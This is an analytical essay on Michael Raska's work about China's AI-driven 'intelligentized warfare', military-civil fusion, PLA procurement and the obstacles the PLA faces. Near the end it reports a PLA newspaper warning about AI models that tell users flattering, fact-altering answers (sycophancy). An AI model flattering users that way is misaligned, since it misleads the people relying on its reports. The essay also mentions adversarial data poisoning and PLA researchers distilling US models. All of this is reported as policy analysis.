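# Michael Raska on China's "intelligentized warfare" and military-civil fusion

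## Who is Michael Raska, and how does he judge whether an army is innovating?

Michael Raska studies military innovation, or how armed forces adopt new weapons and new ways of fighting. He works in Singapore at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a part of Nanyang Technological University, where he is an assistant professor in the Military Transformations Programme. His RSIS staff profile lists a doctorate from the National University of Singapore, a book on military innovation in small states, and a long collaboration with Richard Bitzinger, an analyst of arms industries, with whom he edited *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023). He has taught officers in Singapore, in Australia and at the NATO Defence College, and he sits on the expert advisory group of an international commission on responsible military AI. Since the early 2010s, one of his main subjects has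 been China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answer to the Communist Party. Two Chinese ideas recur in that work. The first is "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's name for the kind of war it expects once AI and autonomous systems are central to fighting. The second is military-civil fusion, the national strategy of joining civilian and military research, industry and administration.

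### The PLA's stages and dates

Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization equips the forces with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization links sensors, weapons and commanders through digital networks. Intelligentization puts AI into weapons, command, intelligence and planning. The PLA is working on all three stages at once.

China's State Council Information Office set out the official timetable in *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The PLA was to "generally achieve" mechanization by 2020, with much better informatization, "basically complete" its modernization by 2035, and become a world-class force by mid-century. About eighteen months before the 2020 deadline, the office conceded that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". It also described intelligent warfare as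 "on the horizon".

The Party added a nearer date, 2027, in October 2020. Business Standard explains that it marks the centenary of the PLA's founding on 1 August 1927. According to the think tank Beyond the Horizon, which followed the date through the Pentagon's annual reports, American analysts understood it as a way to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. China's leader, Xi Jinping, then presented 2027, 2035 and 2049 as the near, middle and far points of one plan. According to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the 2027 goals require "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, a "strategic counterbalance" to the United States in nuclear and other strategic fields, and "strategic deterrence and control" over other countries in the region. American officials take this to mean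 that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

Intelligentization has since become part of ordinary state planning. China adopted the outline of its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, Nishanth P (2026) reads this step as confirming the PLA's direction. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* identifies references to unmanned and intelligent warfare that appeared in no earlier plan under Xi. In *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, Liao and Arostegui (2026) consider this the last major planning cycle before the 2035 benchmark.

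All of these are statements of what a government wants. Raska's framework is a way of finding out what an army has actually done.

### Placing an army on three axes

Raska (2020), in *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*, set out the framework to compare China, Russia and the United States. He acknowledges that much of it is borrowed. He and Bitzinger had used an earlier version in a 2013 chapter on China's place in the global defence economy. Thomas Mahnken, a scholar of strategy, supplied one set of stages, and Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, who study military change, supplied the test for when small changes add up to a large one.

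The conceptual path describes where an army's new ideas come from. An army can emulate another military by importing its tools and methods. It can adapt the means and methods it already has, and enough adaptations may in time amount to something new. Or it can innovate, developing technologies, tactics, strategies and structures more broadly. Raska quotes Farrell and Terriff as saying that all three lead to major military change only when the new means and methods produce new organisational goals, strategies and structures.

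The technological pattern tracks how far an idea has moved from concept to use in the field, using Mahnken's stages. During speculation, officers notice a promising technology or think of a new way to solve an old operational problem. During experimentation, the services set up battle laboratories and trial units to test concepts, weapons and force structures. Implementation begins once the leadership agrees to adopt and refine some of what the trials produced.

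Organisational change measures how much the force itself has altered. Exploration means first attempts to build expertise in a new field. Modernization means steadily upgrading existing capabilities with imported or domestic equipment. Transformation means a "discontinuous" or "disruptive" innovation that meets the aims of long-term policy and strategy.

Organisational change is less independent of the other two axes than a diagram would suggest. Raska defines exploration as including speculation and emulation, and he infers the size of the organisational change from the conceptual path and the technological pattern, so in practice an analyst does not observe it separately.

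The list of signs that implementation has begun is probably the most useful part of Raska's scheme for anyone watching a secretive army from outside. He looks for new formations, doctrine rewritten for the new way of war, funding for the concept, a formal transformation strategy, new branches and career paths, and field exercises that use the new doctrine, organisation or technology. Most of these are expensive and hard to reverse. Showing a prototype at a parade takes much less commitment than promising a generation of officers that they can become generals by flying drones.

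Suppose a mid-sized army watches a foreign war in which small drones do great damage. A few majors write articles about swarms, and the ministry buys forty foreign quadcopters and a translated manual. This is speculation and emulation, so the army is exploring. Two years later, a trial company is flying the drones alongside the artillery, and its engineers have rewritten the software so that one operator can steer twenty of them to find targets for the army's existing guns. The army is now experimenting and adapting, and Raska would call the result modernization because the same guns are firing more accurately. The army reaches implementation when the trial company becomes a permanent regiment with a budget line, a chapter in the field manual, a school, a promotion board and a place in the yearly manoeuvres. If it became a regiment in name but had no school or budget, it would still be an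 experiment. Even implementation need not be transformation, which would take something like disbanding tank brigades and replanning the defence of the border around swarms.

Raska ranks countries' arms industries in three tiers, separately from his assessment of their armies. Tier 1 (1A and 1B) contains the "critical innovators" at the technological frontier. Tier 2 (2A and 2B) contains countries that adapt and modify advanced military technology, and Tier 3 contains countries that copy and reproduce existing technology. A country's tier depends on "hard" capabilities, such as laboratories and clusters of firms, and "soft" ones, such as its politics, institutions and social relations.

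Technology and organisation can easily advance at different speeds. In the 2020 article, Raska describes the United States as leading in technology and concepts but relatively slow to change its organisations. He calls China more of a "fast follower", quick to adopt and adapt what others invent but seldom in the lead.

The framework's lack of scores or thresholds is a real limitation. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether the same drone regiment is a late experiment or early implementation, and the framework has no rule for settling it. A high place on every axis also doesn't prove that an army would fight well.

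### Five earlier waves, and a sixth

The far end of Raska's scale, transformation, is close to what strategists call a revolution in military affairs (RMA): a change in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to alter how wars are fought. Strategists have announced many such revolutions, which Raska sorted into five waves in a 2011 article. In *The Sixth RMA Wave*, Raska (2020) added a sixth, driven by AI. The article came out online in November 2020 and in print in August 2021. He covered the same ground more briefly in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a 2022 chapter for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

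His history starts with Soviet strategists in the early 1980s, who saw a "Military-Technical Revolution" coming out of information technology. The Soviets counted it as the third such revolution, after mechanisation and nuclear weapons (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025, *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*). American thinkers took up and modified the idea in the early 1990s. A phase of plain enthusiasm for technology followed later that decade, and then, in the early 2000s, a broader programme of "defense transformation", parts of which researchers could check against evidence. From 2005, critics attacked the whole idea. Raska counts that backlash as a wave too, so his waves are phases of debate more than of rearmament.

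In the abstract of *The Sixth RMA Wave*, Raska explains the disappointments by saying that ambitions exceeded the available technology, budgets and operational capabilities. Armed forces mostly fitted digital equipment to platforms they already had. For the American experience, he relies on other people's criticism. The strategist Lawrence Freedman argued that officials were using a "new way of thinking and a new way of fighting" to justify virtually every proposal, a symptom of disorientation. Kevin Reynolds charged that budget needs and unrealistic wish lists were driving the programme, with little strategic logic behind it. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan strengthened the sceptics' case, because planners who expected technology to solve strategic problems had not accounted for the enemy's ability to adapt.

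Raska's chapter gives three reasons to expect AI to go differently, and the first is great-power rivalry. For the first time in decades, the United States faces a peer competitor, China, that can mount its own AI revolution. As the technological gap narrows, each side feels a greater need for the next advance. Because of this rivalry, he thinks the main question is now whether Chinese or Russian versions of the AI revolution can cancel out the American one, rather than whether AI will fundamentally change warfare.

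The current wave also draws more heavily than earlier ones on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Large arms makers now share the lead with commercial firms, and armed forces "spin on", or adapt, what those firms invent. This is why military-civil fusion matters so much in Raska's account of China. The shift also lets smaller states take part, and he names Singapore, South Korea and Israel as able to develop niche technologies.

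His last reason is that AI changes what people do in combat. Algorithms may shape commanders' decisions, and lethal autonomous weapons may take over some of the fighting. He cites air forces that are trying out AI "backseaters", which run an aircraft's sensors and navigation. They are also trying out "combat clouds", which are meant to identify targets and assign each one to the most suitable weapon in the air, on the surface or under water.

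Of these two reasons, the commercial one better addresses the problems that Raska says held back earlier waves. If civilian markets pay for much of the research, the technology is less likely to lag behind the ambition, and defence budgets have less to cover. Rivalry is a weaker reason, because the Soviet thinkers of the early 1980s also worked during a superpower rivalry. Raska would answer that today's competition is more complex, since the rivals also depend on each other economically, but it isn't obvious why that should make armies reform faster. Neither reason does much to solve the problem of slow-moving organisations.

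### Is it a revolution?

Puranen and Kukkola cite Raska for the view that advanced AI heralds a new revolution in military affairs (RMA). They contrast this with the view of a more cautious group, who accept that AI matters but consider present systems too unreliable and "brittle" to do more than monitor data streams and operate semi-autonomous drones under human supervision.

The label fits Raska only loosely. The subtitle of his 2020 article, "Disruption in Military Affairs?", is a question, and in it he predicts "significant military changes" rather than a revolution. In the 2022 chapter he goes further and concedes that the information-technology RMA followed a "distinctly less than revolutionary" path over four decades, with incremental and often near-continuous improvements. Large, simultaneous changes in technology, organisation and doctrine were rare. He expects the success of the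 AI wave, too, to depend less on inventions than on steady funding, expertise and institutions able to change.

That answers complaints about pace well enough, and the evidence since then favours slow change. At the end of 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still judged AI to be "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war in Ukraine. Even Chinese enthusiasts expect the change to take decades. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, expect AI to handle routine tasks such as intelligence analysis until about 2030. They expect autonomous drones and small swarms, acting increasingly outside human control, around the 2050s, and AI command of whole formations at an unspecified point in the future.

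Some of the cautious authors make a different objection, that AI can't supply the judgement command requires. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command in war requires abduction, which is reasoning from sparse and unfamiliar evidence to the most likely explanation. Machine learning works by induction, generalising from many past cases. A commander who finds a bridge left standing has to decide whether the enemy forgot it or wants it crossed. On their view, neither more data about other bridges nor more computing power will settle that, because the two kinds of reasoning are not interchangeable. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, similarly concludes that AI cannot reliably complement human judgement about the strategic environment, let alone replace it, and that this judgement will matter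 more as armies come to depend more on AI.

Raska's concession about incremental change does not address this argument. He calls trust in AI systems the critical question and quotes the engineer Missy Cummings on past promises of readiness that ended in costly failures. He also warns that an enemy could feed a system false data so that it draws wrong conclusions, and that this technique, called adversarial machine learning, might prove more disruptive than the AI itself. But he treats these as difficulties for engineers and organisations to work through. In the same chapter he relays, without disputing it, a claim very close to the one Johnson denies, that AI will streamline every step of the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that many officers use as a model of command.

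Hunter and Bowen base their case on machine learning as it stood in 2023, so it fails if later systems reason well about unfamiliar situations. Even if they are right, only part of Raska's argument fails, since cheap drones, better sensors and faster analysis could change armies a great deal while people still make every important decision. The PLA's theorists would lose more of their argument. Many of the Chinese authors in Puranen and Kukkola's study expect commanders and machines to merge into a "hybrid intelligence", and the side whose combination thinks faster to win, whereas the Russian authors mostly keep AI in a supporting role.

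## How does Raska think China will turn civilian AI into military power?

Raska gives his fullest answer in a 2022 chapter with Bitzinger that compares China with Russia. They argue that the PLA wants AI in nearly everything it uses, but civilian companies do most AI research, so China can get the army it wants only by drawing its civilian economy into military work. Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the policy for doing so. They think China is more likely to succeed than Russia because it has more money, a stronger civilian research base and firms such as Huawei and Alibaba that compete worldwide. They also think the effort has barely started and may take decades.

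### What the PLA wants from AI

To Raska and Bitzinger, intelligentized warfare essentially means putting the fourth industrial revolution (4IR) to military use. They use the term 4IR for AI, robotics, quantum computing, big data and related technologies, most of them commercial. They quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, and Greg Grant on what Chinese planners expect, including automated decision-making, "swarm intelligence", "human-machine hybrid intelligence" and autonomous unmanned systems.

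Automated decision-making is meant to shorten the time between seeing a target and firing at it, by having software sort the images and radar tracks, pick out what matters and propose a response. In a swarm, many cheap drones coordinate with each other, so the defender has to deal with all of them at once and the attack can continue even if some are lost. In human-machine teams, people still fight, but with help from robots. Raska and Bitzinger's examples are "loyal wingman" drones, which accompany a crewed aircraft, and naval "motherships". A weapon with enough autonomy could keep working after the enemy had jammed its link to headquarters.

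Raska and Bitzinger report that Chinese military thinkers see AI as the likely key to overtaking the United States. The weaknesses Raska listed in 2020 help explain the appeal. Western arms makers still led in aircraft and missile engines, navigation systems, defence electronics and advanced composites. Catching up in engines means mastering skills rivals have built over decades, whereas the American head start in AI is shorter. In October 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the PLA's Science and Technology Commission, compared intelligentization to overtaking another car by taking a bend more sharply.

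Xi himself raised intelligentization at the Party congress that month, though writers disagree about whether he did. The Chinese text of his report, which the Washington think tank CSIS publishes beside the official English, contains a call to speed up *junshi zhinenghua*, or "military intelligentization". The official translators wrote "speed up development of intelligent military", and China Daily's *Xi Jinping delivers report to CPC congress, stressing socialism* (2017) used the same words, so a search of the English for "intelligentization" will miss the call. The translators also rendered *junmin ronghe*, the Chinese for military-civil fusion, as "military-civilian integration". The call is one clause in a long sentence about training and readiness, but Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology whom Raska and Bitzinger quote, calls it an "authoritative exhortation" that made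 intelligentization a guiding concept for the PLA.

Raska and Bitzinger take most of their account of Chinese military thought from Kania and from Work and Grant. They quote the 2019 defence white paper, but their generalisation about what "the Chinese believe" comes from Work and Grant. The chapter therefore can't count as independent confirmation of what those analysts found. It also makes PLA opinion look more uniform than it is, because Chinese officers use "intelligentization" inconsistently and some have been more sceptical about the idea. This reliance on other analysts matters less for the chapter's claims about budgets and committees, which outsiders can check more easily than beliefs.

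*Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers published by China's National Defence University, offers a partial check on this account. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) says the 2020 edition treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant model of future conflict, a firmer position than the white paper's a year earlier. Like Raska and Bitzinger, Mayer finds that AI, autonomy, big data and cooperation between people and machines are all supposed to produce faster and better decisions. The textbook also emphasizes "cognitive" operations, which try to shape what an enemy's leaders and public believe, but Raska and Bitzinger barely discuss these.

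The more important difference is over who makes decisions. Mayer reads the textbook as saying that operations need flexibility but presenting AI as a way to speed up centralized command, with no plan to give junior officers more freedom. Senior leaders could use AI to follow operations in detail, and the Party might filter the data and outputs of military systems for political reliability. Such control would limit swarms and autonomous weapons, which are most useful when they don't have to wait for orders. Raska and Bitzinger list the technologies without addressing this conflict. Mayer's article is short, and its point about hierarchy draws on other scholars as well as the textbook, so that point is better treated as a plausible reading than as settled PLA doctrine.

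### From the civilian laboratory to the PLA

Raska and Bitzinger's case for MCF starts from the AI wave's reliance on commercial research. *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, a commentary in the journal Insight Turkey, estimates that the world spends about ten times as much on commercial research as on military research. No defence ministry can easily match that alone. The argument doesn't apply to every weapon, and Raska and Bitzinger note that China still develops missiles and submarines largely without MCF.

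The Chinese state funds both its military and civilian technology. China's official defence budget reached $209 billion in 2021, and by its own statistics military spending grew by at least 600 per cent after inflation between 1999 and 2019. In July 2017 the government published a plan for Chinese AI to match the best in the world, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the field by 2030. The state subsidises technology firms and universities and backs "national champions" such as Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, while new AI hubs train engineers. Work and Grant call the 2017 plan the "poster child" for military-civil fusion because it links commercial AI to national defence from the start.

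Money alone wouldn't tell a software company what the PLA needs, so China also built central bodies to connect the two sides. Raska and Bitzinger single out three:

- The Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, created in 2017 under the Party's Central Committee, oversees MCF as a whole and is supposed to speed up the transfer of AI from companies and research institutes to the PLA.
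- The Science and Technology Commission, created in 2016 under the Central Military Commission (the body that commands the PLA), manages military technology strategy and encourages cooperation with civilians.
- The Scientific Research Steering Committee, created in 2017, funds advanced research much as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does in the United States.

They also cited the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, as an active partner for civilians. It had signed agreements with universities and placed officers inside a software company. The PLA abolished the force in April 2024 and divided its work among separate arms for space, cyberspace and information support. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, still describes the fusion commission as the body in charge, with Xi at its head and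 26 senior members from the Party leadership, the government and the military.

China is also, for the first time, encouraging companies outside the defence industry to sell directly to the PLA. Without direct sales, these companies have to supply the PLA through a state arms maker, and so depend on a larger competitor for their orders. Direct sales could also give the state arms makers some competition, which Raska thought in 2020 they lacked almost entirely.

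The last part of the mechanism is access to foreign technology. Much of China's high-tech industry relies on imported technology, designs and manufacturing equipment, so joining civilian industry to the PLA also brings in that industry's foreign suppliers. Raska and Bitzinger say the government encourages private firms to acquire foreign technology for the military. They also quote a US commission's description of a "centrally directed systematic plan" to obtain AI knowledge through recruitment, investment, technology transfer and espionage. A foreign company doing ordinary business in China could become what two other analysts call a "de facto" supplier to the PLA. China's dependence on foreign technology also lets Washington restrict its supply.

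### How new is fusion?

Chinese governments have tried to join the civilian and military economies for decades. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the effort to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state firms to make civilian goods so that their technology would help the civilian economy. Raska's 2020 article starts in 2003 with *Yujun Yumin*, or "locating military potential in civilian capabilities", which aimed instead to strengthen the arms industry with commercial microelectronics, new materials and information technology. He calls this civil-military integration and says Xi raised it to a national strategy in 2016. McFaul and colleagues date the military-civil fusion strategy itself to Hu Jintao in 2007, so the two policies are less clearly separated than their names suggest.

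The Insight Turkey commentary explains most clearly how integration and fusion differ in principle. Under integration, the older policy, a company finishes a product and the military adapts it. Under fusion, civilian and military researchers work together from the earliest stage and both use the results. Suppose a firm is designing a camera for delivery drones. Under integration, the PLA would buy the finished camera and modify it for reconnaissance. Under fusion, military engineers would help design the image-recognition software, and the firm could later sell a civilian version.

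Raska and Bitzinger add that fusion is wider in scope. It is meant to bring the whole civilian industrial base into the PLA's supply chain, it explicitly targets AI and other 4IR technologies, and it treats economic growth and military strength as mutually supportive. It also covers administration, including reserve forces, airspace and mobilization for war. Lee gives the example of the PLA using agreements with delivery companies such as JD Logistics and Deppon to create shared supply hubs.

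Some of this was already present in what Raska called integration. His 2020 article describes select private firms entering defence work, the 2017 commission and the search for foreign dual-use technology. He also describes an older policy of "indigenous innovation", which, despite its name, relied on absorbing other countries' work through joint research, returning students and hacking. The main changes under Xi were the policy's wider reach and the higher rank of the people running it. It would be a bigger change if military and civilian researchers worked together from the first stage, but setting up a commission doesn't prove that they now do.

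### Where the process can fail

Raska and Bitzinger think it is uncertain whether Xi's policy will work better than its predecessors. They draw their account of the obstacles from Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens, who study Chinese defence. Private firms lack access to large, high-tech facilities and experimental instruments. It is also unclear whether they will get the permissions and security clearances for bigger, more sensitive projects. Without these, they may only supply less sensitive components.

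Procurement records now allow a partial test. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They focused on the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Close to three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions.

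The old defence establishment still dominates the top of the list, however. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, led by groups such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. Most contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Many private firms have won contracts, but the figures are compatible with the fear that they get the less important work.

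McFaul and colleagues can't settle that question from the records because they had no access to classified contracts, where a lack of clearances would show most clearly. They also relied on companies' own accounts of their ownership, and they think many of the private vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden links to the state. They don't know whether MCF caused the pattern, since a growing commercial AI industry might have sought military customers anyway.

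Later evidence suggests that the PLA does want outsiders for sensitive work. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, found that the PLA is strikingly open in its tender documents about seeking space, cyber and psychological-warfare capabilities, probably to reach commercial vendors beyond its usual suppliers. At least one private company, in Taiyuan, holds a clearance for classified projects and has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. Private companies can therefore get clearance, though one example doesn't show that it is easy.

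Lee, an Australian Army major, puts more weight on bureaucracy and incentives. State enterprises have more capital than start-ups but prefer protecting their monopoly to innovating, while private technology firms can often earn more from civilian customers. Universities that join MCF must reorganise to meet secrecy rules and accept repeated inspections, and delays and poor coordination then slow the research. Lee also cites a finding that by 2018 fewer than 60 per cent of state firms and 26 per cent of private ones had adopted rules supporting Party control of their decisions, and infers that coercion has had limited success. This inference is weak for 2025 because the figures are old and a company can cooperate with the PLA without adopting such rules. The contract records also weaken the strongest version of the incentives argument, because 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders even though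 most of the contracts on offer were small. McFaul and colleagues suggest that firms bid partly because a public contract can lead to more profitable, non-public ones.

Lee also identifies chips as a weak point for China. The PLA depends on foreign semiconductor technology, and because of American restrictions on companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, demand in the defence industry far exceeds supply. Mayer also expects the shortage to keep China from gaining a decisive advantage in the short term. Raska and Bitzinger recognised China's dependence on imported technology, but their list of obstacles is incomplete because they treated this dependence mainly as a danger for foreign companies and hardly considered how much a cut-off would hurt the PLA.

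Chinese military researchers have found a partial way around the chip problem. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters, drawing partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military-linked institutions using American AI models to train their own. They use distillation, a common industry method in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a powerful model's answers. The smaller model needs much less computing power and can run on the PLA's own equipment.

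Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which deals with intelligence and cyber-warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code and then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Other papers in the review describe shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and running target recognition on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation. AsiaOne names no American model in those two cases, so they are better evidence that distillation is useful to the PLA than that the PLA uses American technology. All four are research projects and still some way from entering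 service.

These cases support Raska and Bitzinger's claim that foreign technology feeds the PLA, but the route is shorter than the one in their chapter. They expected private firms to acquire technology abroad and pass it on. Anthropic says it offers no commercial access to Claude in China, but a military researcher who can reach an American model anyway doesn't need the firm. The practice has spread well beyond the military. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a second Reuters review, of more than 300 documents, found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways as chip controls tightened. China rejects American accusations of improper copying and says US firms have engaged in similar practices. Distillation still leaves the PLA dependent on someone else to build the large model first,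 and on continued access to it.

Despite these difficulties, Raska and Bitzinger do not expect Xi to give up. They argue that Beijing believes AI will reshape military and economic competition and has built its long-term plans around that belief. They also borrow an argument from the analyst Warden that Xi's "personal legitimacy" increasingly depends on MCF and that scaling it back would damage his authority. This is a better explanation of why Xi would persist with MCF than of why it would succeed, because officials have good reason to hide the failures of a policy tied to their leader's reputation.

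So far the prediction has held for China's policy, but not for its use of the term "military-civil fusion". McFaul and colleagues observe that Beijing has used the term less often in public in recent years, while its goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. They consider the reasons unclear. One possibility is that the term had become a liability abroad, where it helped American officials justify restrictions on Chinese companies.

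## How close does he think the PLA is to its aims, and does recent evidence agree?

In 2020 Raska called China "still more of a 'fast follower'" in military research, always catching up with others, or else a niche innovator that leads in a few chosen areas. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports him. The PLA is trying out AI almost everywhere, but there is little public sign that it has combined these systems into a force that can fight with them. Still, the label "follower" may understate how dangerous China is.

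### The 2020 verdict and its grounds

Raska based the verdict on the state arms industry, blaming both its technical gaps in engines, electronics and materials and the way it was run. Decades of central planning had left overlapping planning bodies, a fragmented bureaucracy and widespread corruption. Factories struggled to control quality and standardise their processes, and the big state groups faced no real competition to push them to improve. But he acknowledged the progress of the previous fifteen years and thought China's newer weapons increasingly met the PLA's needs.

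These faults matter more for leading than for following, because a follower can buy, copy or steal a design that already works elsewhere. Leading requires paying for many ideas that fail and then building the one that succeeds to a standard nobody has met before, and a protected company with poor quality control will find both hard.

Raska's chart of China's position on his three axes is older than the article it appears in. He credits the chart to his 2013 chapter with Bitzinger, whereas for Russia and the United States he credits that chapter only with the framework. China's placement therefore predates the 2017 AI plan and the new bodies for military-civil fusion. The article's text is a better guide to what he thought in 2020.

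Being a niche innovator may be enough, depending on what the PLA wants to do. Raska gives the example of the anti-ship ballistic missile, which the PLA could use against aircraft carriers, and cites a 2015 chapter he wrote with Bitzinger. China can threaten American carriers with a missile that might hit them, without the better aircraft engines, extra escorts and years of practice at flying from ships that it would need to match the American fleet. If American commanders believe the missile might hit, they may keep their carriers farther from Taiwan, where the aircraft on board are less useful, and China would benefit without firing. Raska also lists anti-satellite missiles, hypersonic cruise missiles and systems that combine cyber and space capabilities as niches.

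But the missile also depends on fast, accurate tracking. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 14 kilometres in a quarter of an hour. Someone has to find it by satellite or radar, make sure it isn't a tanker, pass its position to a missile unit in another service, and keep updating that position until the missile can find the ship itself. If any of these steps is too slow, even an excellent missile will miss.

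### Did he change his mind?

By 2022 Raska sounded more impressed, calling China a peer competitor that could mount its own AI revolution.

The 2022 remark departs less from the 2020 verdict than it seems to, because the verdict was about what China's arms makers could invent and the remark was about what China could attempt. In their own 2022 chapter, Raska and Bitzinger still thought the effort to turn civilian AI into military power had barely begun. Raska seems to have raised his estimate of China's potential while leaving his estimate of its achievements roughly unchanged.

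### Why integration is the hard part

Raska ended his 2020 assessment of China by saying that results would depend on whether the PLA could fit new technology into joint concepts, meaning plans for the services to fight together. In 2022, writing about armed forces in general, he explained why this is difficult. Armies, navies, air forces and cyber forces each have their own systems for managing a battle. To use AI as its advocates intend, they have to link their organisations, and also link these systems in real time to each other and to sensors, communications, electronic warfare, navigation and precision weapons.

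AI can help with some of this, for instance by sorting data from many sources, but it also brings the problems of trust and deception that Raska raised in the same chapter.

An army that links its systems before it can rely on them may be worse off, because better integration makes misplaced trust more dangerous. If a recognition program on a single ship's radar mistakes a barge fitted with radar reflectors for a destroyer, the error wastes one operator's time. In a fully linked force, the false destroyer appears on every screen, and three units may fire at it before anyone checks. Commanders could add people to check each target, but they would lose some of the speed that made them want AI.

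Chinese military writers have many of the same worries. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* used 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to identify the obstacles Chinese defence experts saw. A newer study from the research organisation RAND, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, most of them from journals and newspapers with PLA ties. Their main subject was using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

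Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers lack real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. From the researchers' work on bandwidth, delays and jamming, Wang and colleagues infer that communication between systems also remains a significant problem. In some of the articles, the researchers worry about personnel too. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, who often struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Officers with these weaknesses are badly placed to notice when a computer's advice is wrong. In June 2026, the PLA's newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu (2026) in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

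These worries haven't reduced the PLA's ambition. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) examined about 370 military theory articles from the PLA Daily in 2023, 132 of them on intelligentization. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, concluded that the PLA knows the dangers well. Its writers note that battlefield data is unlabelled, incomplete and full of enemy deception, so methods that work on internet data may fail in war. They press on because they expect AI to create new forms of war in which today's difficulties no longer matter. One article compares those difficulties to the horse manure in the streets of early twentieth-century London, a problem that the motor car removed.

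Takagi is wary of this reasoning. Air-power theorists in the 1920s thought that bombing alone could defeat a country, and the Second World War proved them wrong. But Germany also developed its theory of armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 it beat a French army that had more and better tanks. This matters for Raska's verdict because a fast follower copies a way of fighting that somebody else has tested. These authors want the PLA to design its own, though that doesn't show it can.

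Takagi's survey found extensive discussion of weapons escaping control and of unintended escalation, while the survey by Wang and colleagues found little on either. Takagi used a newspaper's theory pages, and Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals from later years. The PLA's theorists may worry about these dangers more than its engineers do, or the engineers may discuss them in classified journals.

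### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchasing documents are closer to practice than journal articles, because they reflect a decision to spend money and not just what officers and researchers are thinking about. For its February 2026 study, CSET collected more than 9,000 unclassified, AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Researchers identified them with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset by hand, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

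They found experiments in every domain of warfare. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to automatically match intelligence from several sources by target location. Many were for use at sea, including tools to combine sensor data for tracking ships and to pick out submarines by sonar. Anti-ship missiles depend on this work, so the PLA appears to be funding the right part of the problem.

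Most of the budgets were small, and deadlines were often only three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign of prototyping and trials, and it found no requests for major weapons systems. It also found that many bidding rules required companies to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest firms. The study is good evidence of what the PLA wants and how widely it is experimenting, but it leaves out everything classified and can't show which projects worked or which products reached the troops.

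Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judges that outsiders cannot say accurately how far AI has spread through the PLA's forces, because they lack systematic and reliable access to information. She places AI-enabled command on a "distant" horizon and lists political risk, bias, unreliability and shortages of good data and talent as the main obstacles. Her view is close to Raska's but not wholly independent of it, since Raska and Bitzinger took their account of the obstacles to military-civil fusion from earlier work that she co-wrote. She suggests using Chinese civilians' success with AI decision-making tools as a rough guide to what the PLA could do later.

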